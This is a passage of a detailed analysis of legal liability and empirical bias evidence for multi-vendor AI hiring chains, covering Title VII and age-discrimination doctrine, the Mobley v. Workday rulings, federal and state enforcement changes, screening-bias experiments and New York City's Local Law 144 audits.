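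The choice of defendant matters too, since the exception concerns the elements of "a respondent's" process. If she sues the employer, the whole chain is arguably the employer's process. If she sues only B as the employer's legal agent, B can answer that its own ratio was 0.88 and that it had no part in what A did. It would be easier to sue the vendor over one bad stage and the employer over the accumulated result.

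### Who gains when the logs are missing?

If Vendor A kept no record of whom it removed, the defendants benefit at first, because a rejected woman can't show which practice excluded her. But the missing record may also be her best argument for the exception, since nobody can separate A's effect from B's. If the court agrees, she can use the figure of 0.66, and the employer must justify the entire chain.

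The employer would reply that "not capable of separation" describes how a process works, and that A's filter and B's score are separate steps even if the vendors deleted the data. The height-and-weight example supports that reading, but the reading would let a company defeat a claim by keeping no records, which a court should be reluctant to accept. The statute's wording doesn't settle the point.

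Missing records can also hurt a vendor that contributed little to the gap. Under the same provision, a defendant who shows that a specific practice does not cause the impact does not have to justify that practice. With good logs, Vendor C could argue that the difference at its own stage, 25% against 22%, is small enough to be chance. Without them, it may have to share the blame for the whole chain. The vendor that caused most of the gap benefits most from the missing logs. If the employer never recorded the sex of its applicants, nobody can calculate even the 0.66, and the exception does not help her.

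The Guidelines partly address this by allowing federal agencies to infer that a selection process has an adverse impact if the employer has not kept the required data and employs few members of a group compared with the labour market. But the inference is for the agencies to draw, and they have largely stopped bringing such cases.

An applicant who sues can demand records from the other side, but may not be able to get some tests. The spring ruling on privilege in *Mobley* concerned bias tests that Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction. According to Epstein Becker Green, the plaintiffs can still seek the underlying data on the tools' performance and pay an expert to repeat the calculations. If no one kept the data, the expert can't repeat them.

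### Can older applicants bring these claims at all?

The only collective Judge Lin has certified in *Mobley* is for age discrimination claims, and two federal appeals courts have held that applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the age statute.

Richard Villarreal was 49 when he applied for a sales job at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in 2007. A contractor screened the applications using guidelines that favoured people two or three years out of college and instructed reviewers to avoid those with eight to ten years in sales. Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, applied to CareFusion for a job limited to people with no more than seven years' experience. The full Eleventh Circuit ruled against Villarreal in 2016, and the full Seventh Circuit ruled against Kleber in 2019.

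The majorities' argument depends on a few words in the age statute. Title VII forbids an employer to classify its "employees or applicants for employment" in ways that tend to deprive anyone of opportunities. Congress added the words about applicants in 1972. The age statute has nearly the same sentence, but it mentions only employees, and it also covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's "status as an employee". The majorities concluded that someone who has never worked for the company has no such status. The dissenters relied on the words "any individual" in the same sentence. They also argued that it would be odd for a law about the difficulty older people have in finding work to leave out the people who are looking for it.

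On 6 March 2026 Lin refused to follow the two appeals courts, whose decisions don't bind her. Workday argued that Congress had tried and failed to amend the statute to cover applicants, and that after *Loper Bright* the employment commission's contrary view no longer supported covering them. Lin rejected both arguments. According to Chang, she answered that the 2017 ruling she relied on, from her own district, had not depended on deference, and that a court may still give an agency's view some weight.

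Courts disagree about whether older job applicants can bring cases like *Mobley v. Workday*. Trial judges have divided, the Ninth Circuit has not decided the question, and the appeals courts that considered it most fully ruled that applicants cannot. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up the order as "not much, carry on", since courts have allowed such cases for years, but that makes the law sound more settled than it is. Workday can raise the question again on appeal after a final judgment, and if it wins, the age collective's claim fails regardless of the statistics.

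Even if Lin is right, older applicants have a harder case than women or Black applicants. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that *Wards Cove* still governs the age statute, because the 1991 Act changed only Title VII's rules. So older applicants have to isolate the specific practice, without Title VII's exception for elements that can't be separated. The employer can also defend the practice with any reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity. In a chain of several vendors with poor records, these two differences could decide the case.

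Disability claims depend less on comparing selection rates. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that screen out or tend to screen out people with disabilities, so a plaintiff may be able to rely on how a criterion works instead. In March Lin dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because, as Bussing explains, the complaint did not show that the software could detect either condition. In June she allowed a disability claim to proceed on the theory that the tools penalise employment gaps that correlate with medical leave, according to Epstein Becker Green.

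### The federal government steps back

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 gave disparate impact cases low priority and declared it federal policy to eliminate such liability "in all contexts". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has since stopped investigating charges that rest on disparate impact, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only member appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers are using more AI tools, which can contain "inherent biases".

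An applicant must still file a charge with the commission and receive a notice of her right to sue before she can go to court under Title VII. But she loses an investigator who could have demanded the employer's records at no cost to her. That may be the biggest practical loss when a claim involves several vendors' software, because she needs the records to know which agent to name.

In February 2026 the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether the commission's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel answered on 9 June that it was not. It argued that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race in order to get their numbers right, and that the doctrine survives only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. It proposed three limits:

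- An employer needs to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are presumptively job related.
- Plaintiffs must show from the first complaint onwards that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- They must also prove that an alternative would work equally well, including on cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

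Few claims against a hiring chain would survive these limits. The memo does not discuss AI scores, but a vendor would surely compare its score to an aptitude test. The second limit would require the applicant to identify the responsible agent before she had seen any logs. According to a footnote, the employer's defence can't work unless the challenger identifies a specific practice. The Office never mentions the exception Congress wrote for inseparable processes.

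The memo raises a real concern. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam in which white candidates had done better, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself discrimination. An employer that sees 0.66 in its own figures may be tempted to add women to the shortlist. But the more lenient test the Office proposes fits the statute badly. In the 1991 Act, Congress said it was restoring the concepts of business necessity and job relatedness as they stood before *Wards Cove*, and it put the burden of proving them on the employer. The Office takes much of its test from a 2015 housing case and a 2026 voting rights case.

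Morenoff (2026), in *Title VII's Classification Bar*, goes further, arguing that Title VII never covered disparate impact. By this account, the Senate passed the statute in 1964 only after Senator Everett Dirksen got the word "intentionally" added to its section on remedies, partly in response to an Illinois official's ruling against an aptitude test at Motorola. This history is evidence about the 1964 statute but weaker evidence about the later law, because the committee reports on the 1972 amendments cited *Griggs* with approval and Congress wrote the three steps into the statute in 1991. Morenoff replies that the 1991 Act left the list of prohibited acts unchanged.

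The Justice Department announced that businesses could now use such hiring practices "without fear" of violating Title VII merely because outcomes differ between groups. The department can't guarantee that, because its memo doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026), and judges are free to disagree with it. The memo also doesn't address the age discrimination statute, so it doesn't directly help Workday against the age discrimination collective action.

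The Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, appear to still be in force, but probably not for long. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. The government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The change would not bind the other agencies that use the Guidelines, according to the National Law Review. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that OPM, the federal personnel office, has already removed them from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July. A separate proposal covers the Guidelines' record-keeping duties, according to the law firm Seyfarth. For chains of AI agents, losing those duties could matter more than losing the four-fifths rule, because anyone can still compare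 selection rates without the rule, but only if someone has kept the counts.

The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workers. Hsu (2026) reported on 8 December, in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, that the commission had voted two to one to do so, after six decades of using the figures to look for signs of discrimination. The reports cover people already on the payroll, so they could not show which agent rejected whom. But they could show that a company hired few people from a group, which often prompts questions about its software.

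Fourteen state attorneys general have moved in the opposite direction, issuing joint guidance on 17 September 2026 that defends disparate impact liability as lawful and enforceable under federal and state law (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). Applicants in those states may still find a public investigator willing to ask each vendor for its counts.

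## What do experiments show about bias in AI screening and its human reviewers?

Men and women who apply for a job may differ in training or experience, so a gap in their selection rates doesn't show what caused it. To isolate the software's effect, researchers give it applications that are identical except for a signal of race, sex or age. Economists tested human recruiters this way first. In a 2022 experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large U.S. companies, and applicants with distinctively white names got more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Within the same employer, the gap was 1.6 percentage points.

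### Tests that change only the name

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied that design to 14 language models. Each model read a real posting for an entry-level job and a short candidate profile, then answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. In the test for racial bias, each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles with the same education, job history, age and sex but different names.

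GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, invited white-named candidates 2.1 percentage points more often than Black-named ones, and men 1.9 points more often than women. No later model significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Ten of the twelve later models in the sex comparison favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on either measure. Title VII also protects men and white applicants, so the newer pattern creates legal risk for employers.

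Such a gap lowers the impact ratio more when fewer people pass. If a stage passes 50% of one group and 47% of another, the ratio is 0.94. If it passes 10% and 7%, the ratio is 0.70, which is below four-fifths.

The test was also simpler than real screening, because the models gave one-word answers with no visible reasoning and had no employer's criteria to apply. The claim that bias reversed after 2023 is based on a single model from that year.

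Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less evidence of bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, about two would be expected to look significant by chance. Their method also detected artificial disparities they had planted, at roughly the right size, so it could find bias. But the models recognised the more transparent tests almost every time, and they may treat real applications differently. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured.

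Results also differ between models within a single experiment. The name tests in *Can AI Judge You?* produced 29 significant differences for Nemotron and none for MiniMax, DeepSeek or GPT-OSS. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that act on applications, reports that 4 of its 34 results stayed significant after correction.

### Other signals, other outputs

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but used different names, titles, pronouns, memberships and descriptive phrases to signal identity. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

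The male version got the higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Differences by race were less consistent. The weakness is that the researchers described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". When they used the same words for both versions, the name, title and pronouns alone explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect, and the wording explained the rest.

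These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' findings, because salary estimates and interview invitations are different outputs. A model could select women for interviews more often and still estimate lower salaries for them, and an employer that checked only selection rates would miss the salary gap.

Keita and colleagues also summarise two 2025 experiments that found larger or more complicated effects. Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic hiring context. The resulting gaps in interview rates reached 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it scored women higher but Black men lower. An auditor who compares all women with all men, and all Black applicants with all white ones, could miss the lower scores for Black men.

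The result of a bias test can also depend on which cue signals a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways. A screening tool that is unaffected by names may therefore still be affected by a club membership that signals the same group.

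Age is the biggest gap in this evidence, although the collective in *Mobley* consists of people aged 40 and over. Gao and colleagues kept age the same within each pair, and Keita and colleagues didn't vary it. Prompting models for general statements about older workers wouldn't fill the gap, because a model can produce statements in favor of hiring them and still give a lower score to a résumé with a 1985 graduation date.

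### When applicants use AI as well

Many applicants now write their résumés with the same kinds of models that employers use to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people before such tools were common and had several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, rewrite only the summary at the top. They then asked each model to choose between its own version and the original.

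In the experiments, the major models chose their own summaries over human-written ones in about 84% to 91% of pairs (a gap of 67 to 82 percentage points), after adjusting for writing quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%.

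The models saw only the two summaries, without the rest of the résumé or a job posting. That left them little to judge except style, so the experiment probably overstates the effect in real screening.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions closer to real ones. Eleven newer and older models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored the applications, producing 414,000 evaluations. When the evaluators saw only the letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked its own letters and Gemini 3 Flash's well above the middle. When the evaluators also saw the CVs, the largest average preference for any writer fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale.

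Even a small preference can change who makes a cut-off. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs free on a laptop, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. The mismatch pushed about two of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. Random variation in the scores displaced about two more, even when everyone used the same model.

No candidate in this experiment had applied for the job, and an AI wrote every letter, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens to people who write their own. Discrimination law doesn't protect people based on which writing tool they use. But if older applicants use these tools less, the preference would also lower their selection rate, which neither team tested.

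### Do several agents add to the bias or cancel it?

None of the experiments above ran a hiring chain like the invented one, and there is little direct evidence on such chains. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* comes closest. In its simpler procedure, one model reads the posting and the résumé together. In the other, one agent sees only the posting and questions a second agent that sees only the résumé. Fixed rules turn the agents' evolving scores into a decision.

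On 600 constructed applications, the two-agent procedure raised the pass rate from 33.3% to 39.3% with GPT-5.5 and from 34.0% to 35.5% with Claude Opus 4.7. With GPT-5.5, it did more than relax the standard, because it added 42 borderline applications to those that passed and dropped six strong ones.

The researchers then lowered the single model's cut-off until both procedures passed similar numbers of borderline applications. With GPT-5.5, 43 applications passed all three of the single model's runs and 36 passed all three of the two agents' runs, but only 24 were in both groups. The experiment can't show whether the two groups differ by race or sex, because the résumés carried placeholder names and the researchers made no demographic comparison.

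One agent could also pass bias to the next through the text it writes. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines résumé summaries that a language model words differently depending on the applicant's name, and looks for effects in extreme cases that averages hide. Vendor B's brief explanations of its scores could carry such bias to Vendor C, even if C never sees a name.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports that groups of agents can develop a collective bias when they debate. Its mathematical model predicts that this happens once the agents' tendency to conform passes a threshold. The tasks were investment recommendations and judging other models' answers, not hiring, but the result is a reason to test hiring agents that debate candidates. It is less relevant to chains that pass results in only one direction.

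A decisive test would need real applicants whose race, sex and age the researchers know, plus matched copies of their applications with those signals changed. Researchers would then run the same applications in four ways:

- each agent alone, on everyone
- the whole chain in order
- the chain with later agents unable to see earlier scores and comments
- a single tool that passes the same number of people

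If the agents' separate results predicted the results of the whole chain, employers could rely on each vendor's own tests. If hiding the scores and comments narrowed the gaps, that would mean those messages were passing bias from one agent to the next. Researchers would have to repeat every run because models can give different answers to the same input.

Researchers would also need about 3,200 separate applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between final selection rates of 10% and 8%. The studies by Keita and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues drew on the same public collection of 2,484 résumés.

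### Does a recruiter's review undo the bias?

Vendors answer these concerns by pointing to the recruiter who makes the final choice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 University of Washington experiment, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested that safeguard by analysing the choices of 528 people recruited online. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, with work histories of similar quality. Two of these were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified.

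The participants first chose without help, then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had set the recommendations in advance, partly by copying the bias they measured in real models. Because participants had to pick three people, most choices favoured one group two to one. For high-status jobs, they produced these results:

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant picked mostly white candidates |
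|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately against them | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no significant preference of their own, but they reproduced the AI's moderate biases almost exactly and resisted its extreme ones slightly. Even those who called the recommendations poor followed them. When the AI recommended no white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants' chance of picking mostly white candidates was about 45 percentage points lower than with no AI. Hiring experience made no measurable difference, but few participants had much. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand appeared to shift choices by about 13%, but no individual comparison was significant.

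The participants had no stake in the outcome, worked under a strict time limit and chose between near-identical candidates, so a recommendation was an easy tie-breaker. Professional recruiters may depart from the software more often. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research on smaller applicant pools in which candidates from the bottom half of the ranking reached the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

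The experiment makes it plausible to allege that recruiters almost never depart from a vendor's recommendations, which would make the vendor a legal agent under Chang's test, but a plaintiff would still need the employer's own records. It also weakens the argument that human review corrects a biased score. The participants at least saw every candidate, including those the AI had passed over, whereas the recruiter in the invented case can't advance anyone below Vendor C's cutoff.

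### One vendor, many rejections

An applicant rejected by one employer may not get a fresh chance at another that uses the same software. Researchers call this shared dependence an algorithmic monoculture.

Bommasani and colleagues studied real AI screening decisions, using the vendor pymetrics's records of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each job, a model compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees and decided whether to recommend them. The vendor reused a person's results for up to 330 days.

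Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined each job separately, as in U.S. guidance, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. A vendor's pooled average can therefore look fair even when the software has an adverse impact in particular jobs. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased.

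This study is behind the July 2026 reports of racial bias in California. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) cites it alongside the state's new rules and links to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), which announced it in May. But the applicants came from around the world, with more in London than in any other city. PYMNTS writes that about 40,000 more applications from "qualified" Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if rates had been equal. The number is right, but the researchers had no measure of who was qualified. The software scored applicants on games, not résumés, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models.

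The researchers also counted applicants whom the software rejected for every position they applied to. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions were independent, the vendor's average rejection rate of 42% would leave about 3% with none. The 10% was also significantly higher than the study's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. In the 2022 experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, where 108 companies made their own decisions, the same calculation showed no more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

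In a simulation, the researchers scored 939 applicants with 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But applicants would have had to apply to about 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The study couldn't show whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well, so some of the repeated rejections may have been correct.

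That possibility is part of a wider dispute over algorithmic monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine three objections to monoculture and warn against condemning it through a quick analogy with agriculture. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes theoretical work on both sides. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that companies sharing one algorithm may hire weaker applicants than companies using separate, less accurate methods. In a later model, sharing an algorithm can leave applicants better off on average.

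An average gain doesn't help a person whom every employer rejects, and the law offers that person little recourse. Discrimination statutes apply only if the rejections are linked to a protected trait. The Fair Credit Reporting Act could help if a false record caused the rejections, because correcting the record at the vendor would correct it for every employer that uses that vendor.

Using several vendors may not solve the problem either. Bommasani and colleagues note that models from different companies can reject the same people, especially when they share training data or an underlying model. If three vendors' products all ran on one language model, the employer would count three separate judgements of an applicant, but the second and third might mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

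## Who must audit the tools for bias?

Employers have little reason to publish bias tests of their own hiring software unless a law requires it. New York City passed the first such law in the world, *Local Law 144* (2021), according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it. The law bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

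### What the employer has to do

The Council defined such a tool as a process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. The process must issue a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The definition excludes spreadsheets, calculators and databases. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, later narrowed it. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires that a computer at least partly identify the inputs and how much each one counts.

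The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so a low rate for Black women is visible even when the average for all women is higher. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so a minimal audit wouldn't test for the age bias alleged in *Mobley*. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its website that gives the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios.

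The employer must also tell candidates that it will use the tool at least ten business days beforehand, and describe the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Only candidates who live in the city have a right to this notice. Candidates can also ask in writing what type of data the tool collects and where it comes from, and the employer has 30 days to answer. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, if one is available, but the rule doesn't require the employer to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to "opt out", which overstates what the rule gives candidates.

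If the employer's coordinating agent finds Vendor B through an Agent Card after applications arrive, the employer can't have met these deadlines for posting B's audit or describing what B assesses. To comply, the employer would have to limit the agent's choice to vendors whose audits and notices are already on the employer's website.

The penalty is $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each later one, according to the Rules of the City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule*. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, but the higher amounts apply only if the employer has already settled or lost a case under the same provision within two years. A failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation. If that means one violation for each person, an employer that failed to notify 1,000 New Yorkers would owe $375,000 at the lowest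 rate. *Null Compliance* notes more generally that the law doesn't make clear what counts as one violation. Applicants can't sue under Local Law 144, but it doesn't affect their discrimination claims.

### Using a vendor's audit

New York City makes employers, rather than the vendors that create hiring tools, responsible for auditing the tools for bias, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). *Null Compliance* gives two reasons for putting the duty on employers. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere, and discrimination law focuses on the employer's decision.

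In practice, the vendor often has the data. It may commission an independent audit with records from several customers, and an employer may rely on that audit in some circumstances:

- An employer that has never used the tool can rely on other employers' records, or on test data if too few real records exist.
- An employer that has used the tool can rely on pooled records only if it gave the auditor its own.
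- An employer with enough records of its own for a statistically significant audit can't use test data instead.

The department has set no standard for statistical significance or for test data. It also doesn't require the pooled records to come from similar jobs, so the average can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as it did at pymetrics.

The rule's example of a pooled audit shows how much the result can depend on missing data. A vendor supplies records of 2,571 people who applied to several employers. The tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. The calculation leaves out another 250 people, who appear only in a note because their sex or race was unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would be below 0.8. The auditor must report how many people were left out but may not use software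 to guess their sex or race.

In the invented case, an employer using Vendor B for the first time could comply by publishing an audit based on data from B's other customers, even though that audit can't show how B treats the applicants Vendor A lets through.

### How the audit treats a score

A scoring tool may not select anyone, so the city uses a different rate:

scoring rate = people in a group who score above the median of everyone scored ÷ people in that group whom the tool scored

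The impact ratio then compares scoring rates instead of selection rates. In the rule's example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". It scores 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.82. The ratio for Asian women is 0.33, because 25% of them score above the median compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so that 25% is three people.

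A vendor can calculate this ratio without knowing what score each customer requires, which is convenient for pooled audits, but the result may have little to do with who gets an interview. Suppose Vendor B scores 400 men and 340 women, and half of each group lands above the median, so the ratio is 1.0. If Vendor C then takes the 83 highest scorers, 50 men and 33 women, the selection rates are 12.5% and 9.7%, a ratio of 0.78. B's published audit would still report 1.0, even though the employer interviews from the top of B's ranking.

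### Which agents in the chain need an audit?

The law covers a tool only if its output is used "to substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. Under the department's rule, a tool meets this test if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgement.

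Vendor A's filter fits the first meaning because when it drops an applicant, the employer considers nothing else about that person. The recruiter weighs many factors before choosing whom to interview, but only for people on the shortlist. The rule also treats screening at any stage as an employment decision, and one of its examples requires an audit of a tool that only screens résumés early in the process. So if each agent removes people, each probably needs its own audit.

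A can still avoid the audit requirement if its software only applies criteria that the hiring manager wrote, because the computer hasn't chosen the inputs or their importance. The collective in *Mobley* excludes people screened in this way for a similar reason.

The second meaning produces odd results when the outputs are combined. Suppose the three agents score every applicant on skills, experience and likely performance, and a formula averages the scores. The scores have equal weight, so none of the agents seems to need an audit. If the employer raises one score's weight from a third to 40%, the agent that produced it needs an audit, but the other two still don't.

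| How the employer uses three outputs | Which agents need an audit |
|---|---|
| Each agent removes people before the next one sees them | Probably all three |
| A formula averages three equal scores and the lowest totals drop out | Perhaps none alone, though the combined score may count as a tool |
| The same formula, with weights of 40%, 30% and 30% | The one with 40%, and perhaps the combined score |
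| A recruiter reads every application and treats the scores as background | Perhaps none |

The city could answer the equal-weights argument by treating the combined score as the tool. The statute covers "any computational process" derived from machine learning, and an average of three models' scores is arguably one. If that average alone determines which candidates drop out, the employer relies solely on it. The employer would reply that its staff chose the weights, so no computer determined how much each score counts. The stronger argument is that the combined score is covered, because the models determined what went into each score. But neither the rule nor the department's answers address several agents working together.

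If the coordinating agent is a language model that reads all three scores and their written reasons, it gives the scores no fixed weights and nobody can tell which one counted most, so the second test is almost useless. But the agent's shortlist is a simplified output, and the employer relies solely on it to reject everyone not on it, so the company's audit duty applies to the coordinating agent.

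The third meaning will rarely matter when the recruiter comes last in the chain. It would apply if the recruiter wanted to interview someone but the employer's system blocked the interview because the match score was too low.

The law does not cover searches for possible applicants. The department defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, and its answers exclude software that scans a résumé bank or contacts possible applicants. An employer that uses an agent such as LinkedIn's to find people needs no audit for that search, even if it returns few women. If the same agent later ranks those who apply, the law may cover the ranking.

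### Does anyone have to audit the whole chain?

The duty applies to each tool, so an employer with three covered agents can comply by publishing three summaries. In the invented case, each agent's ratio would be above 0.8, but the whole chain's ratio would be 0.66. The employer would have to publish the chain's ratio only if the city treated the chain, or the coordinating agent that runs it, as one tool.

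According to the department's answers, Local Law 144 requires no specific action based on the audit results, so even an audit that revealed the 0.66 would not force any change. The employer could post a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without violating the law. It would still have to comply with federal, state and city discrimination laws, and a rejected applicant could quote the figure in a lawsuit. The audit is a disclosure, so an "audited" tool does not necessarily treat groups equally.

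### How many employers comply?

In the law's first months, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was outside the definition, or might have run an audit and chosen not to publish it. The paper's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance".

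Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers responded to the law by avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. They may have been cautious about a real risk of bias, or they may have given up useful software, and the number of audits doesn't show which.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. New York City keeps no central collection, and some companies erased earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address.

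In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. This discrepancy matters more than the low number of audits, because these employers had accepted that the law covered them.

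The staff also made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm advises employers on these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. A complaint system that few callers can reach will receive few complaints, so the low number is weak evidence that employers comply.

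The department promised improvements, such as better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department that has more money and staff under Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, and that is enforcing the law more aggressively in general. That makes action against employers more likely but is not evidence that Local Law 144 is a priority.

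The New York City Council's only new measure on these tools in early 2026, *Local Law 25* (2026), orders a study of how they affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. It does not change Local Law 144. The report is due three months after the study ends, but the law sets no deadline for the study.

### Tests that only the lawyers see

An employer or vendor that privately tests a tool for bias may create evidence for someone who sues it. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler reduced that risk on 28 May 2026, when she refused in *Mobley* to make Workday hand over the data, code and results of its bias tests. She ruled that they were covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers for legal advice.

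The plaintiffs relied on *Upjohn* (1981), in which the Supreme Court held that the privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. They argued that data scientists had written the code and that a company can't make a file secret by assigning a lawyer to it. Favro explains in *AI Governance* that Beeler disagreed because Workday's lawyers had selected the data to advise the company, so handing over the tests could reveal the lawyers' thinking. Workday had also given access only to people who needed the tests for legal advice and had not sent them to a regulator.

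The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived the privilege by publicly mentioning its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive it. Judge Lin left the ruling in place on 24 June, though it doesn't bind other courts. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, warns that a company that defends itself in court with good test results risks having to disclose the tests.

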